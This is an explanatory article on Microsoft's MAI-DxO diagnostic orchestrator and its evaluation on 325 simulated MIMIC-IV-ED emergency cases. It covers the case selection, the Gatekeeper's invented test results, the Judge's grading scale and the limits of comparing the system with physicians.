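# Microsoft's MAI-DxO on 325 emergency department cases from MIMIC-IV-ED

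## MAI-DxO and why emergency cases were added to its test

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, reached the right diagnosis in 80.3% of 325 simulated cases based on real emergency department records, according to a paper that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. Physicians in the same simulation scored 46.8%.

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a layer of prompts and software that guides a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, in deciding what to ask a patient, which tests to order and when to stop and give a diagnosis. It is not itself a medical model. The patients are simulated. One language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and answers requests for information. Another, the Judge, grades the final answer against the reference diagnosis, which is the one treated as correct for that case.

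Before the *Science* paper, Microsoft had published results for MAI-DxO only on the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) prints to teach physicians. Those results were striking, but they did not show whether the system could also diagnose the patients who come to a hospital on an ordinary day. Microsoft added the emergency cases to try to find out.

### Sequential diagnosis

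A physician rarely starts with all the facts. When someone comes in short of breath, the physician lists the conditions that could explain it. This list is called the differential diagnosis. Each answer or test result makes some conditions more or less likely, or rules them out, and the physician uses the updated list to choose the next question or test. Reaching a diagnosis step by step like this is called sequential diagnosis. It requires medical knowledge, as well as judgment about which question or test will reveal the most for its cost and discomfort, and when the evidence is good enough to stop.

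Most tests of medical AI give the model a tidy paragraph that already contains the history, examination and test results, and often a list of answers to pick from. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced MAI-DxO, argues that this format can overstate a model's competence, because whoever wrote the paragraph has already decided which facts matter. The format can also hide bad habits, such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI and co-wrote the preprint, made the same complaint in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

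In 1968, G. Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett published a program that diagnosed patients in steps. In the 1980s and 1990s, Eric Horvitz, another of the preprint's authors, helped build similar systems for pathology and trauma care. Those programs reached expert level in their narrow fields, but they didn't spread because specialists had to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases. A general language model doesn't need specialists to do this, which is a large part of why stepwise diagnosis by machine has become practical across medicine.

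### How MAI-DxO works

A single language model plays a panel of five physicians. The prompt gives each one a title and a job:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the differential diagnosis, cut down to the three likeliest conditions with a probability for each, and revises the probabilities after every new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round, favoring those that best separate the leading conditions. A test that would look the same under both of two rival diagnoses is worth little here, however reasonable it might seem for the symptoms.
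- Dr. Challenger argues against the current favorite, points to evidence that doesn't fit, and proposes tests that could prove the favorite wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship watches the bill, swaps in cheaper tests where they would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones unlikely to change anything.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning hangs together.

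The panel debates in writing and must end each round by asking up to five questions, ordering tests, or committing to a diagnosis. It can commit only once its certainty has passed a threshold, and doing so ends the case.

Nori and colleagues printed a transcript showing the routine on one case. NEJM published the case on 26 June 2025 and the researchers ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, so the write-up was very unlikely to be in the underlying model's training data. The opening summary described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue around the heart and blood vessels and at the back of the abdomen. MAI-DxO spent three rounds asking about symptoms, medicines, past operations, exposures and family history. The panel then ranked three candidates: IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that makes tissue swell and scar; Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder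 in which certain immune cells build up in the organs; and lymphoma. It ordered a cheap blood test for IgG4 and some routine blood work. Dr. Stewardship contributed only one line, approving the order.

The IgG4 level came back normal. The panel moved IgG4-related disease down to third place and Erdheim-Chester up to first, and ordered a biopsy, writing down in advance which findings would prove the new favorite. It added X-rays of the leg bones, since Erdheim-Chester typically leaves a mark there and lymphoma seldom does. The biopsy report matched what the panel had written down. (The Gatekeeper had invented both the IgG4 level and the biopsy report to fit the case, as it does when a test is missing from the file.)

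To test whether the panel adds anything to the language model it runs on, the researchers also ran each model alone with a short plain prompt (the baseline model) and read through cases where MAI-DxO and the baseline disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, as the baseline model, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of simulated spending. MAI-DxO, also running on o3, raised the possibility of a toxin inside the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted blood test supported this, for a total of $795 in simulated spending.

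The *Science* paper describes a similar case with a newer model, retold in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease, ordered test after test, and settled on a combination of causes that didn't include the real one. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with a past gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, checked the patient's vitamin C, and found scurvy.

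The 2025 preprint does not report how often the panel correctly diagnosed a case that the baseline model got wrong, or the reverse, so these stories explain how the roles could help but don't measure how much they do.

MAI-DxO also comes in several operating modes, which trade accuracy against cost. Under their 2025 names, from the cheapest to the most expensive, they were:

- Instant Answer: a diagnosis from the opening summary alone. This is really a check on how much the summary gives away.
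- Question Only: the panel may question the patient but order no tests, so the cost is that of one physician visit, which the researchers set at $300.
- Budgeted: the panel works toward a spending limit, sees an estimated price for each test, and can cancel an order after seeing it.
- Unconstrained, or "no budget": the full panel, with no limit and no running total.
- Ensemble: several panels work the same case independently and a further panel chooses among their answers. The cost covers every test that any of them ordered, with duplicates counted once.

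Running the language model cost around 15 cents a case with o3, while the tests were priced in the hundreds or thousands of dollars. The modes therefore differ in cost almost entirely because of the tests they order.

### The 2025 preprint

Microsoft released the preprint in June 2025. Its NEJM set contained 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025. The researchers withheld the 56 most recent cases from the development team until the methods were final. Most of those 56 were published after the models' training data ended, which reduces the chance that a model had memorized the answers.

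The human comparison included 21 physicians in the US and the UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians typed their questions and orders into a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper. They saw only the 56 held-back cases, completed 36 each on average, and took about 12 minutes per case.

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
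|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, closed-book | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 as baseline model | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' row covers only the 56 recent cases, while the other rows cover the full set. This difference does not seem to have favored the AI systems, because they tended to do better on the recent cases than on the full set.

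The table shows that little of the gap between physicians and MAI-DxO came from the panel. With a plain prompt, o3 already scored 78.6%, and even GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, scored 49.3%, more than the best of the 21 physicians (41%). The no-budget panel took about $3,100 off o3's average bill, but its gain of 3.3 percentage points was not statistically significant. The ensemble's gain was significant. Weaker models gained more from the panel, and the average improvement across models from several companies was 11 points. So the main reason to use MAI-DxO with a strong model, at least in 2025, was to lower costs.

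The physicians' 19.9% is probably best read as a measure of what experienced generalists can do alone and from memory on cases that a journal selected for being hard. The physicians worked without search engines, language models or any other online reference. Nori and colleagues had a decent reason for the ban, since the NEJM cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer, but no generalist practices without these references. In a real clinic, most of these patients would also have gone on to a specialist, and the study included no specialists.

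### The gap and the *Science* version

The choice of cases was a more basic problem than the conditions the physicians worked under. NEJM picks its cases for difficulty and teaching value. A few end in a common illness (one turned out to be Covid-19 pneumonia), but none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a benign condition. Microsoft's researchers therefore wrote that they did not know whether the gains on hard cases would carry over to common conditions, and that they could not measure false positives.

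A false positive here is a diagnosis of disease in someone who doesn't have it, so an evaluation can count false positives only if it includes some patients with nothing much wrong. Without such patients, the only penalty for a system that suspects disease too readily is the cost of the tests it orders. A system that treated every cough as a possible rare cancer might do very well on the NEJM set, where a cough often turns out to be something remarkable, but in a general clinic it would send many well people for scans and biopsies. Nothing in the preprint suggests that MAI-DxO behaved like this, but the NEJM set could not have revealed it. Nori and colleagues called for new collections of cases in which diseases appear about as often as they do in real life.

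At the time, the researchers were still submitting the work for peer review. The version that *Science* published about sixteen months later has the same title and fifteen authors, with Harsha Nori listed first. It adds three things to the evaluation.

The most important addition is the set of 325 emergency cases drawn from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of de-identified emergency department records. A second group of physicians was also allowed to use search engines and other references, which partly answers the complaint about the 19.9% figure. This group scored about 36% on the NEJM cases, against 83% for MAI-DxO, but the comparison still did not include specialists. The researchers also tried newer underlying models. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's announcement, they tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, among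 others, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

Microsoft has also opened the benchmark to other researchers, a step its developers were only exploring in 2025. *SDBench*, the project's web page (by Nori, Daswani and colleagues), links to the code and both sets of cases. Researchers need a license from the journal to use the NEJM set. The emergency set is available through PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, to people who complete its training and accept its terms of use.

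IT之家 reports that Microsoft's announcement described the emergency set as common emergency department visits and put MAI-DxO's accuracy on them at 1.7 times that of physicians. The results can help resolve the doubt raised in the preprint about everyday conditions only to the extent that the cases are everyday ones, and the doubt about false positives only if some of the patients had nothing seriously wrong with them.

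## The 325 emergency department cases

The patients in the emergency set came to one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. All had something wrong with them, and most, perhaps all, were ill enough for the hospital to admit them. These cases are closer to ordinary medicine than the NEJM cases, but they are not a representative sample of emergency department patients.

### What MIMIC-IV-ED records

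*MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital that provides specialist care. For each stay, the database records the times of arrival and departure, the patient's gender and race, how they arrived (on foot, by ambulance, or occasionally by helicopter), and how the visit ended. Patients went home, were admitted, transferred elsewhere, left before anyone had seen them, or died.

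Five more tables hold the medical details. The triage table has the first measurements of temperature, pulse, breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure and pain, along with the patient's reason for coming and an urgency score from 1 (most severe) to 5. The other four list later vital signs, the medicines the patient was already taking, the drugs the department's automated cabinet dispensed, and up to nine diagnosis codes.

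The MIMIC-IV-ED tables are not enough to build a simulated patient. They don't include how the illness began, examination findings, blood results or scans, so a Gatekeeper using only these tables could not answer a physician's question about whether chest pain had spread to the arm. Researchers also need MIMIC-IV, the larger hospital database that MIMIC-IV-ED belongs to. The two share patient numbers, so researchers can link an emergency visit to laboratory results, prescriptions, any intensive care stays and doctors' notes. A third database adds chest X-rays for some of the same patients.

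On the benchmark's project page, Nori and colleagues describe the emergency cases as "closer in form to discharge summaries." A hospital doctor writes a discharge summary when an inpatient leaves, recording why the patient came, what the doctors found and did, and what they concluded. The history and findings in the 325 cases therefore very likely come from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, and Microsoft probably used MIMIC-IV-ED mainly to pick out patients who had arrived through the emergency department.

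A discharge summary covers the whole stay. If a patient arrived on Monday with a fever and a scan on Thursday showed an abscess, the summary includes Thursday's scan, and a physician in the simulation could order it straight away. This makes the task closer to diagnosing an inpatient than to emergency medicine, where a physician has a few hours and often needs only to rule out the most dangerous causes and decide whom to admit.

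Before releasing the data, Johnson and colleagues removed information that could identify patients, following the "Safe Harbor" rule in US privacy law. They replaced identifiers with random numbers and shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, keeping events in their original order. Software replaced identifying details in the free text with three underscores. Little of this should affect a diagnosis, though it could occasionally remove a clue. For example, if a note says that a patient "returned from ___ last week", the missing place name might have suggested malaria.

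### From 425,000 visits to 325 cases

The emergency set contains fewer than one case for every 1,300 visits in the database, so Microsoft's method of choosing them matters a lot. Nori and colleagues' project page does not give the selection rules, the number of records they started with, or the ages, complaints and diagnoses of the patients they selected. Researchers who obtain the cases through PhysioNet can at least tabulate the patients' characteristics themselves.

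The rules for selecting cases can affect scores. Suppose one team draws admitted patients at random. Many would have three or four illnesses at once, and some would have doctors who never settled on an explanation. Another team keeps only records with detailed notes and a single clear diagnosis, because those are easier to simulate and grade. The second team's cases would probably be easier to solve, so the same physicians and AI would score higher on them.

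Some filtering is unavoidable because the Judge cannot grade a case that has no agreed answer. Filtering for clear cases would probably raise the scores of both physicians and AI. It is therefore a bigger problem for using the 80.3% score to predict how MAI-DxO would perform in a hospital than for comparing MAI-DxO with physicians.

According to the project page, the benchmark has training, validation and test sets, and the published results cover the validation and test sets together. Developers conventionally use validation cases to choose between versions of a system, and Microsoft's developers used all the NEJM cases this way except 56 that they held back. If the emergency set follows the same plan, the developers also had access to some of its 325 cases. This access seems to have done little harm with the NEJM cases, since MAI-DxO's accuracy did not drop on the hidden ones.

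Each case opens with a short summary that is not supposed to reveal the diagnosis. In the NEJM set, these summaries were typically two or three sentences long, according to the preprint by Nori and colleagues. One described a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure, and already included his lung imaging result and a blood measurement. The triage desk at Beth Israel usually recorded just a few terms separated by commas. If the emergency summaries resemble the NEJM ones, the physician or AI starts with a more organized picture than a patient at the desk would provide.

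### The reference diagnosis

For an NEJM case, the reference diagnosis is the one in the published article, which a journal has reviewed. A hospital record has no equivalent. It offers several candidates, and they can disagree:

- The emergency department's billing codes. Trained coders assign these after the patient leaves the department. The first code is usually the most relevant, but it reflects only what the department knew, which may be no more than a symptom.
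- The billing codes for the hospital stay. MIMIC-IV holds these separately, and they reflect the full investigation. They still exist to get the hospital paid.
- The diagnosis in the discharge summary, in the words of the doctors who treated the patient.

The choice of reference diagnosis could change how well an answer scores. For example, a hypothetical 78-year-old woman arrives feverish and confused. The emergency department's code is "altered mental status," the first code for her hospital stay is sepsis, and her discharge summary gives a kidney infection with delirium. A physician in the simulation who answers "kidney infection with delirium" would match the summary exactly. The same answer would look incomplete compared with the hospital code and far more specific than the emergency department's code.

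Nori and colleagues do not say on the project page where the "ground truth" comes from. The discharge summary is the most likely source, since the cases resemble discharge summaries. It would also be the most sensible of the three, because it draws on the whole stay and was not written for billing.

A discharge diagnosis can still be wrong. Doctors sometimes treat the most likely cause, see the patient improve, and record that cause without confirming it. If they were mistaken, the Judge would mark a correct answer wrong and accept an answer that repeated their mistake. If one reference diagnosis in ten were wrong, a perfect diagnostician would score only 90%.

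The notes are also biased toward the diagnosis the doctor reached. A doctor who has decided on pneumonia will describe the cough and the crackling lungs in detail and may leave out a sore calf that would have suggested a blood clot. Anyone who works through the case later will find plenty of support for pneumonia. Making the physician or AI ask for each finding reduces this bias, but the available findings are still mostly those the treating doctors thought worth recording.

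### Are these routine cases?

Microsoft describes the cases as common emergency department visits, which could mean that the complaints and diseases are common or that the patients are typical of those who come in. The first is plausible, since pneumonia, heart failure and kidney infections are common reasons for hospital admission. Few such cases would be published in NEJM.

The second is much harder to defend. Johnson and colleagues write that emergency patients range from people with mild abrasions to people with life-threatening heart complications. Someone with an abrasion goes home without a discharge summary. Press reports describe the 325 cases as hospital admissions, which fits the form of the records. Microsoft's researchers write in the *Science* paper that neither the NEJM set nor the emergency set includes healthy patients or benign encounters.

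The database includes many patients who went home, so in principle Microsoft could have used some of them. It probably left them out because their notes were missing. For these patients, the emergency tables give vital signs, medicines and a few codes, but no written account of the visit for the Gatekeeper to draw on. Microsoft would have had to invent most of a case about a harmless stomach ache.

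Many of the diseases therefore seem "routine," although no case mix has been published. The patients were not typical of emergency department visitors, most of whom go home the same day.

### Why the set cannot measure false positives

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who come in with chest pain, 100 have a dangerous cause, such as a heart attack or a clot in the lungs. The other 900 have a pulled muscle, heartburn or no cause that anyone can find. Two diagnostic systems, A and B, each detect 90 of the 100 dangerous cases, but they differ in how often they raise a false alarm.

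| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases recognized, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms, out of 900 harmless cases | 18 | 270 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 30% |
| Share of all alarms that are right | 83% | 25% |

System B would be unsuitable for a hospital because three-quarters of its alarms would be false. It would send 270 people with no dangerous condition for further tests, and perhaps treatment.

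Without the 900 harmless cases, both systems score 90%, and the results show no difference between them. The false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of people without the disease, so it is undefined when the set contains no such people. Like the 90% here, MAI-DxO's 80.3% is the share of ill patients whose illness the system identified. Its rate of false alarms among healthy people could be low or high.

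A set of ill patients can still reveal some false positives. If MAI-DxO diagnosed a lung clot in someone who had pneumonia, the Judge would count an error, and researchers could work out how often the system confuses one illness with another. But they couldn't measure how often it diagnoses illness in people who have none, which matters more in a waiting room.

Adding some harmless cases from among the admitted patients would only partly solve the problem, because serious disease is more common among admitted patients than in the waiting room. Suppose the hospital admits 90 of the 100 people in danger and 60 of the other 900. Then 60% of the 150 admitted patients have a dangerous cause, compared with 10% of the people in the waiting room. If System B performs as before, it raises 81 correct alarms and 18 false ones on the ward, so 82% of its alarms are correct, up from 25%.

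Even 82% may be too high, because the hospital presumably admitted those 60 people for looking ill, and System B would probably get them wrong more often than the rest. Testing only admitted patients also leaves out the ten people in danger whom the hospital sent home, and a second opinion could have helped them most.

The absence of well patients might also bias the comparison against physicians. Doctors who see many patients learn that most chest pain is harmless, and they get used to not investigating every possibility. When every patient is ill, that restraint can only lower their scores, while a system that always looks for a disease is not penalized. The size of this effect is unknown, and it could be small if the physicians realized early on that every case had a real diagnosis.

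### Real notes from one hospital

The emergency set is still clearly better than published case reports in some ways. The doctors at Beth Israel wrote their summaries for whoever treated the patient next, not to teach, so the notes are more likely to include old illnesses, long medicine lists and irrelevant findings. A system that treats every detail as a clue could make mistakes on such notes.

Privacy also lets a physician consult references on an emergency case without stumbling on the answer, because people can't find a Beth Israel discharge summary with a search engine, as they might an NEJM article.

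The emergency department cases all come from Beth Israel, a large teaching hospital in Boston. Nori and colleagues note on the project page that the NEJM cases appear in the journal as *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*, which is another large teaching hospital in the city. Adding the emergency department cases therefore broadens the evaluation only somewhat, because MAI-DxO's results still rest mostly on records from two Boston hospitals with ready access to specialists and scanners. Several other studies of diagnostic AI also use Beth Israel's records, so their results are not fully independent.

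Johnson and colleagues warn that the data may contain biases from the hospital's own habits of testing and record-keeping, as well as implausible measurements and missing records of treatment. Even major interventions, such as inserting a breathing tube, are often hard to find in the tables. Discharge summaries should fill many of these gaps, since a doctor would seldom leave out something so important.

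The records also end in 2019, so the set contains no patients with Covid-19. The shifted dates hide the year. Unless the case materials mentioned it, a physician or an AI working on these cases in 2026 could reasonably have ordered a Covid test for a patient with a fever and a cough, even though the illness came before the pandemic.

Like any set of old records, MIMIC-IV shows only what happened to these patients under the doctors they had. It cannot show whether an earlier or cheaper diagnosis from MAI-DxO would have left them better off. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about the whole simulation and mentions that a hospital study is planned.

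### Could the models have seen the records before?

If a discharge summary was in a language model's training data, the model might reproduce the diagnosis rather than infer it from the case. The researchers guarded against this in the NEJM set by using recent cases. They cannot do so here because every record dates from 2019 or earlier, and Johnson and colleagues first released MIMIC-IV-ED in June 2021, years before GPT-5 appeared.

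The main protection is the restriction on access. Besides the training and terms of use, PhysioNet requires proof of identity, and a web scraper cannot get past any of these steps. *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) is a public sample available without them. But MIMIC-IV-ED consists of tables without doctors' notes, so the sample would reveal little about a case built from a discharge summary.

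Researchers seem to take the privacy of such notes seriously. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* used MIMIC-IV notes to develop and test open-source models, which a hospital or university can run on its own computers. It tested commercial models such as GPT-4o on published case reports instead, explaining that those models "generally cannot process privacy-sensitive clinical notes."

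Still, many people hold copies of these databases, and one careless upload could put notes on the open web. Most of the 325 cases seem unlikely to have been in the models' training data, but nobody outside the companies that trained them can rule it out. Any that were would give MAI-DxO and the baseline models an advantage over the physicians, who had not memorized the files.

When Johnson and colleagues released version 2.2 of the database in January 2023, they removed 22,625 stays and kept those patients as a private test set, which future releases will also exclude. A cleaner test may be possible using cases built from those patients, because they would be much less likely to have reached any model's training data.

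## How each encounter was simulated and scored

Two language models run the simulation. The Gatekeeper answers questions and test orders in text, and the Judge grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures for MAI-DxO and the physicians are only as reliable as these two models.

In the 2025 study by Nori and colleagues, physicians made one request at a time, while MAI-DxO could send several together. This difference doesn't seem to have affected accuracy. When the researchers limited MAI-DxO to one request at a time on the 56 held-back NEJM cases, it again scored 83.9%, at a lower cost.

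### An example encounter

The 2025 preprint includes only one full transcript, for the NEJM case of Erdheim-Chester disease. The emergency patient in the following example and all his results are invented, but the rules come from the preprint.

The physician knows only that a 74-year-old man has come to the emergency department after a day of fever, shaking chills and upper abdominal pain. The Gatekeeper and the Judge have the full case file, which gives the diagnosis as acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, due to a stone in the common bile duct. Doctors treat this potentially fatal infection with antibiotics and by draining the blocked duct.

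The physician asks where the pain is and whether the patient has had it before. The Gatekeeper finds the answer in the file and replies that the pain is under the right ribs, and that he had two milder attacks after meals in the spring. It doesn't mention that his eyes are yellow, because the physician hasn't asked about them. When the physician asks for the examination findings, the Gatekeeper gives a temperature of 39.2°C, a pulse of 112, yellow eyes and tenderness under the right ribs.

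The physician then orders "blood work," and the Gatekeeper politely refuses because the order is too vague. The physician instead orders a complete blood count and a liver panel, which are specific enough. The results show a high white cell count and a bilirubin level several times the normal limit. When the physician asks whether this means a blocked bile duct, the Gatekeeper refuses again because it may report results but not interpret them or hint at a diagnosis.

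It also holds back every scan until someone orders it. An ultrasound shows a bile duct widened to 11 millimeters and stones in the gallbladder, but not the stone in the duct, which ultrasound often misses.

The strictest rule covers findings that can settle a diagnosis by themselves. The Gatekeeper gives these out only in response to the exact test that would reveal them. For example, this man's file records that his doctors passed an endoscope down to the opening of the bile duct and removed the stone. The Gatekeeper should not mention this in response to a general question about how he has been.

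The rule on scans seems to have a gap, judging from the published transcript. While taking the history of the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, MAI-DxO asked whether she had had any recent scans and what they showed. The Gatekeeper replied with detailed findings from two CT scans and an MRI, none of which MAI-DxO had ordered. A question costs nothing beyond the physician visit. The answer is defensible, because a real doctor would also ask about earlier scans. In an emergency case, though, the same question might bring up a scan from later in the hospital stay. Physicians could also have used this shortcut if they thought of it.

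The encounter ends once the physician gives a diagnosis, but MAI-DxO gets a chance to reconsider. After its first diagnosis, its own software asks whether it is sure and whether another test or question might help. In the transcript, MAI-DxO repeated its answer. The preprint does not mention a similar prompt for the physicians.

### When the file has no answer

Suppose the physician orders an MRI scan of the bile ducts after the ultrasound. The order is sensible, but the file contains no result because the treating doctors were confident enough to go straight to the endoscope.

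In pilot studies with physicians and language models, Nori and colleagues had the first version of the Gatekeeper reply "Not Available" to requests for details missing from the published cases. They found that a significant fraction of requests were for such details, and that the reply gave away information about the diagnosis. A case file contains the tests that the treating doctors thought worth doing on their way to the diagnosis now counted as correct, so a missing test suggests that the physician requesting it is on the wrong track.

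In some cases, a reply of "Not Available" comes close to ruling out a disease without a test result or any medical reasoning. Doctors usually confirm a blood clot in the lungs with one particular kind of CT scan, so if the man with the fever had turned out to have a clot, that scan would almost certainly be in his file. Someone who noticed this pattern could work through a list of diseases just by checking which tests existed, and even someone who didn't notice it might drop a reasonable idea after two or three such replies.

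When the case file lacked a result, the researchers had the Gatekeeper invent one. The invented result had to be realistic and consistent with the rest of the case, and nothing marked it as invented. Nori and colleagues describe the same approach on the 2026 project page.

In the transcript, which the researchers labeled afterwards, 12 of the Gatekeeper's 21 answers to MAI-DxO were synthetic, or made up, including most of those about symptoms and exposures. One case can't establish a typical rate, but the rate could well be higher in the emergency set because discharge summaries are usually shorter than NEJM case reports, which run to several pages.

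The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so a test result it invents can be consistent with the case and still favor the correct answer. When MAI-DxO ordered X-rays of the woman's leg bones, the invented report described symmetrical hardening along the shafts, the classic sign of Erdheim-Chester disease. The invented biopsy also supported that diagnosis. A physician or AI that has guessed correctly may therefore get clearer confirmation than in a hospital, where biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue and X-rays can be ambiguous.

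Keeping every invented result neutral would cause a different problem. If the man's MRI showed normal bile ducts, the physician would have strong evidence against the correct diagnosis and might reasonably turn to hepatitis or an inflamed gallbladder. Neutral results are harmless when the test was a poor choice, but they are most misleading when a physician investigates the right disease with a test that the treating doctors didn't order.

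Consistent results can mislead too, if the reference diagnosis is wrong. For example, the man might really have had a small liver abscess. If his doctors assumed cholangitis and he recovered on antibiotics, the discharge summary would list cholangitis. A physician in the simulation might suspect an abscess and order a CT scan, which the man never had. The Gatekeeper treats cholangitis as the correct answer, so it would probably invent a scan result showing a healthy liver. The physician would then give up the correct diagnosis because of an invented result that supports the error in the record.

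The Gatekeeper may also have to fill in details removed for privacy. If it invents a low-risk destination for a patient's recent trip, it could make the physician less likely to consider a tropical infection.

Physicians and AI systems get invented results under the same rules, so these results don't obviously favor either side. They could slightly favor language models if textbook findings suit a system that learned much of its medicine from text. Comparing scores between encounters with many invented results and those with few could test this.

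### How the Judge grades a diagnosis

The Judge compares the final answer with the reference diagnosis on five points: the core disease, its cause, its location in the body, how specific the answer is, and whether it is complete. It can also read the whole case file. Different names for the same disease count as equivalent. The Judge then gives a single score, using definitions that physicians wrote.

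The right-hand column below applies those definitions to the invented patient, whose reference diagnosis is acute cholangitis caused by a stone in the common bile duct. These scores are illustrative and did not come from the Judge.

| Score | Definition, in brief | An answer that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same as the reference diagnosis, or more specific, with only related details added | Acute cholangitis from a bile duct stone, with *E. coli* in the blood (if the file confirms it) |
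| 4 | The core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off; management would remain largely unchanged | Acute cholangitis |
| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error that would change the work-up or outlook, or with an unrelated diagnosis added | Acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance, such as an effect of the disease without its cause | Sepsis |
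| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on it would probably cause harm | Heart attack |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct, and everything else counts as wrong. The reasoning behind the pass mark is practical. A doctor who writes "acute cholangitis" without mentioning the stone will still give antibiotics and have the duct drained, and will find the stone in the process. A doctor who writes "acute cholecystitis" may call a surgeon to take out the gallbladder while the infected duct stays blocked. (A strict grader might give that answer a 2, as a different disease in the same category. It fails either way.)

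Recognizing "sepsis," the body's dangerous reaction to an infection, would be useful in an emergency department because the man would get fluids and antibiotics within the hour, which is most of what he needs at first. But the diagnosis doesn't identify the site of the infection, so it scores 2 and counts as incorrect, just as "heart attack" does. Passing can therefore require a more specific diagnosis than an emergency physician needs before admitting a patient, and an accuracy of 46.8% doesn't mean that physicians would have mismanaged the other 53.2% of patients in their first few hours.

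The rule about unrelated diagnoses could also matter more for emergency patients than for NEJM ones, because many older patients in hospital have two or three things wrong with them, while NEJM cases usually build toward one answer. An answer of "cholangitis and pneumonia" would score 3 if the man's lungs were clear, which sensibly stops people from listing several diseases and hoping that one is right. But if the reference diagnosis named both diseases, "cholangitis" alone might not pass. The definitions allow a missing component if management would stay largely the same, and leaving pneumonia untreated doesn't fit that description well.

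### Checks on the Gatekeeper and the Judge

For the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, some real and some synthetic. The reviewers looked for clues that gave away the diagnosis, findings from tests no one had ordered, interpretation of results, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight responses (1.6%) but, after discussing them as a group, concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

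That rate is low per response, but each encounter contains many responses. The physicians in the preprint averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. If each response answered one request and the problems were spread evenly, about one encounter in five would include a response that a reviewer might flag. The effect on scores was probably small, since none of the eight problem responses revealed the answer.

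The review mostly tested whether the Gatekeeper revealed information it should have withheld. The preprint doesn't report a separate check of whether the invented results were medically plausible, such as a comparison with results from similar patients. An invented lab value could reveal nothing and still be unlikely in a patient with that disease.

To check the Judge, physicians working at Microsoft independently graded 112 diagnoses. Half were MAI-DxO's answers to the 56 held-back cases in its most accurate mode, and half were physicians' answers, one chosen at random for each case. The researchers then compared these grades with the Judge's as passes or fails, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement.

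Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is needed because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the Judge passes 49 of 56 answers, and the physicians pass those 49 and three more, they agree on 53 of 56, or 94.6%. Two graders passing answers at random at the same rates would be expected to agree on 82.1%. Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.125) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (0.179), or 0.70.

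Those counts are hypothetical, but 0.70 is the kappa that Nori and colleagues report for MAI-DxO's answers, compared with 0.87 for the physicians' answers. The lower figure makes agreement look worse than it was, because when most answers pass, chance agreement is high and two or three disagreements are enough to lower kappa a lot. In all, the Judge and the physicians disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses.

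In four of those five disagreements, the physicians thought the Judge had been too strict, so it wrongly accepted at most one of the 112 answers. Leniency was a concern because the Judge and the version of MAI-DxO behind the preprint's main results both ran on OpenAI's o3, and the Judge might have been biased toward answers that resembled its own. The sample is small and the physicians were Microsoft's own, but the results show no sign of this bias.

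All of these checks used NEJM cases, and the project page doesn't report repeating them on emergency records. Repeating them would be useful because a discharge summary mixes findings with the doctors' conclusions, often in the same sentence, so the Gatekeeper has more to filter out. It probably also has more to invent, and the Judge has to deal with patients who have several illnesses at once.

It is also unclear which models played the Gatekeeper and the Judge in 2026. In the preprint, the Gatekeeper was o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and the Judge was o3. On the project page, Nori and colleagues say only that the chosen configuration fixes both roles. They list GPT-5 as the default model for the diagnostic agent being tested, not for these roles. If Microsoft changed the Gatekeeper or the Judge after 2025, the earlier checks would apply only loosely, even to the NEJM cases. Other researchers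 could run their own checks with the published prompts and code.

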